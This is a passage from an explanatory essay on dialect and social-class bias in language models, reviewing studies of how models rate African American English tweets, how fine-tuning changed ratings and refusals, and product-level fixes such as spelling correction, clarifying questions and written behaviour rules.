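*Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* tried this kind of training on dialect. Three models rated 2,019 tweets in African American English, and their standard-English translations, from 1 to 5 on 12 traits such as intelligence, politeness and laziness. The models generally rated the dialect versions worse, and the gaps were larger when they saw both versions together, by 52% on average for DeepSeek-V3.

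The team then fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to give both versions of each tweet the score it had originally given the standard-English one. They chose the standard-English scores because these were less negative, not because they considered standard English better.

When the trained model rated tweets separately, the gap shrank for about half the traits, including laziness and incoherence, but grew for others, including aggression and rudeness. The paper's introduction lists intelligence as improved, but its results section lists it as worse. The bias was larger when the model saw both tweets together, and training on separate tweets did little to reduce it. In that setting, the gap shrank for four traits and grew for eight.

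Refusals changed more clearly:

| | African American English | Standard English | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 42% | 39% | 3 points |
| After fine-tuning | 5.46% | 2.85% | 2.61 points |

Training made refusals much rarer in both dialects but hardly reduced the absolute gap between them. The relative gap grew, since the model refused dialect tweets 8% more often than the other tweets before training and nearly twice as often afterwards. A company that reported only the fall in refusals would miss this growth in the relative gap.

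Fewer refusals may not have been an improvement. The model had usually refused on the grounds that it shouldn't profile or judge people, which is reasonable when asked to rate a stranger's intelligence from a tweet. The training examples all contained scores, so they may only have taught the model to comply. Also, the experiment measured how the model rated tweets, not how it answered the people who wrote them.

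### Changing the product

Companies can also make changes outside the model, such as correcting a message before it reaches the model. For the second tenant, a spelling checker could turn "evicton" into "eviction" without changing what the message says about the ten days or the arrears.

The spelling checker could help only a little, because GPT-5.2 lost just 1.3 points of accuracy in maths when words were misspelled at about the tenant's rate. If the checker caused wrong answers to 2% of messages by changing their meaning, it would do more harm than good. Heavier rewriting is riskier. When Hu and colleagues compressed casual speech into short questions, the meaning sometimes changed.

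*LLMs Silently Correct African American English* points out that translating dialect into standard English first also erases the dialect. A product could limit both problems by giving the model the original message along with the translation.

A clarifying question can draw out facts the user left out, which correction can't supply. *Asking Clarifying Questions for Preference Elicitation With Large Language Models* (2025) fine-tuned one of Google's Gemma models to ask questions that fill in a user's profile. The model's score on Rouge, a measure of how closely text matches a reference, rose from 0.4 to 0.68. The users were simulated, and the study did not test dialect or class. Its questions were also about tastes, while a tenant facing eviction has more need of questions about the notice and the deadline. Because each question takes effort to answer, the model should give any urgent advice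 first, such as to check whether the landlord needs a court order before moving out.

Showing users what the model assumes about them would let them correct a wrong guess. Chen and colleagues built a control panel that did this for social class. In an ordinary product, a simple sentence might work better, such as "I've listed free services first because you said money is tight." The user could then ask for paid ones too. But people may not want to read a chatbot's estimate of their class, and a panel helps only those who notice it and know what to change. Chen and colleagues' small trial can't show whether poorer users would benefit.

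Developers also write down how their models should behave, as in Anthropic's constitution for Claude and OpenAI's Model Spec. A rule that a model must never leave out a fact, an option or a right because of a user's spelling, dialect or schooling would be easier to test than a general commitment to fairness, because auditors could compare the answers to prompts that differ only in those traits.

Telling a model to ignore dialect doesn't ensure that it will. In the side-by-side study, the researchers also told Llama 3.1 8B that people can express the same meaning in different dialects and that dialect should not influence its scores. This reduced the gap for some traits, but the results varied between runs. Training a model on the rule may work better than putting it in a prompt, though a developer would still need to compare the model's answers before and after training.
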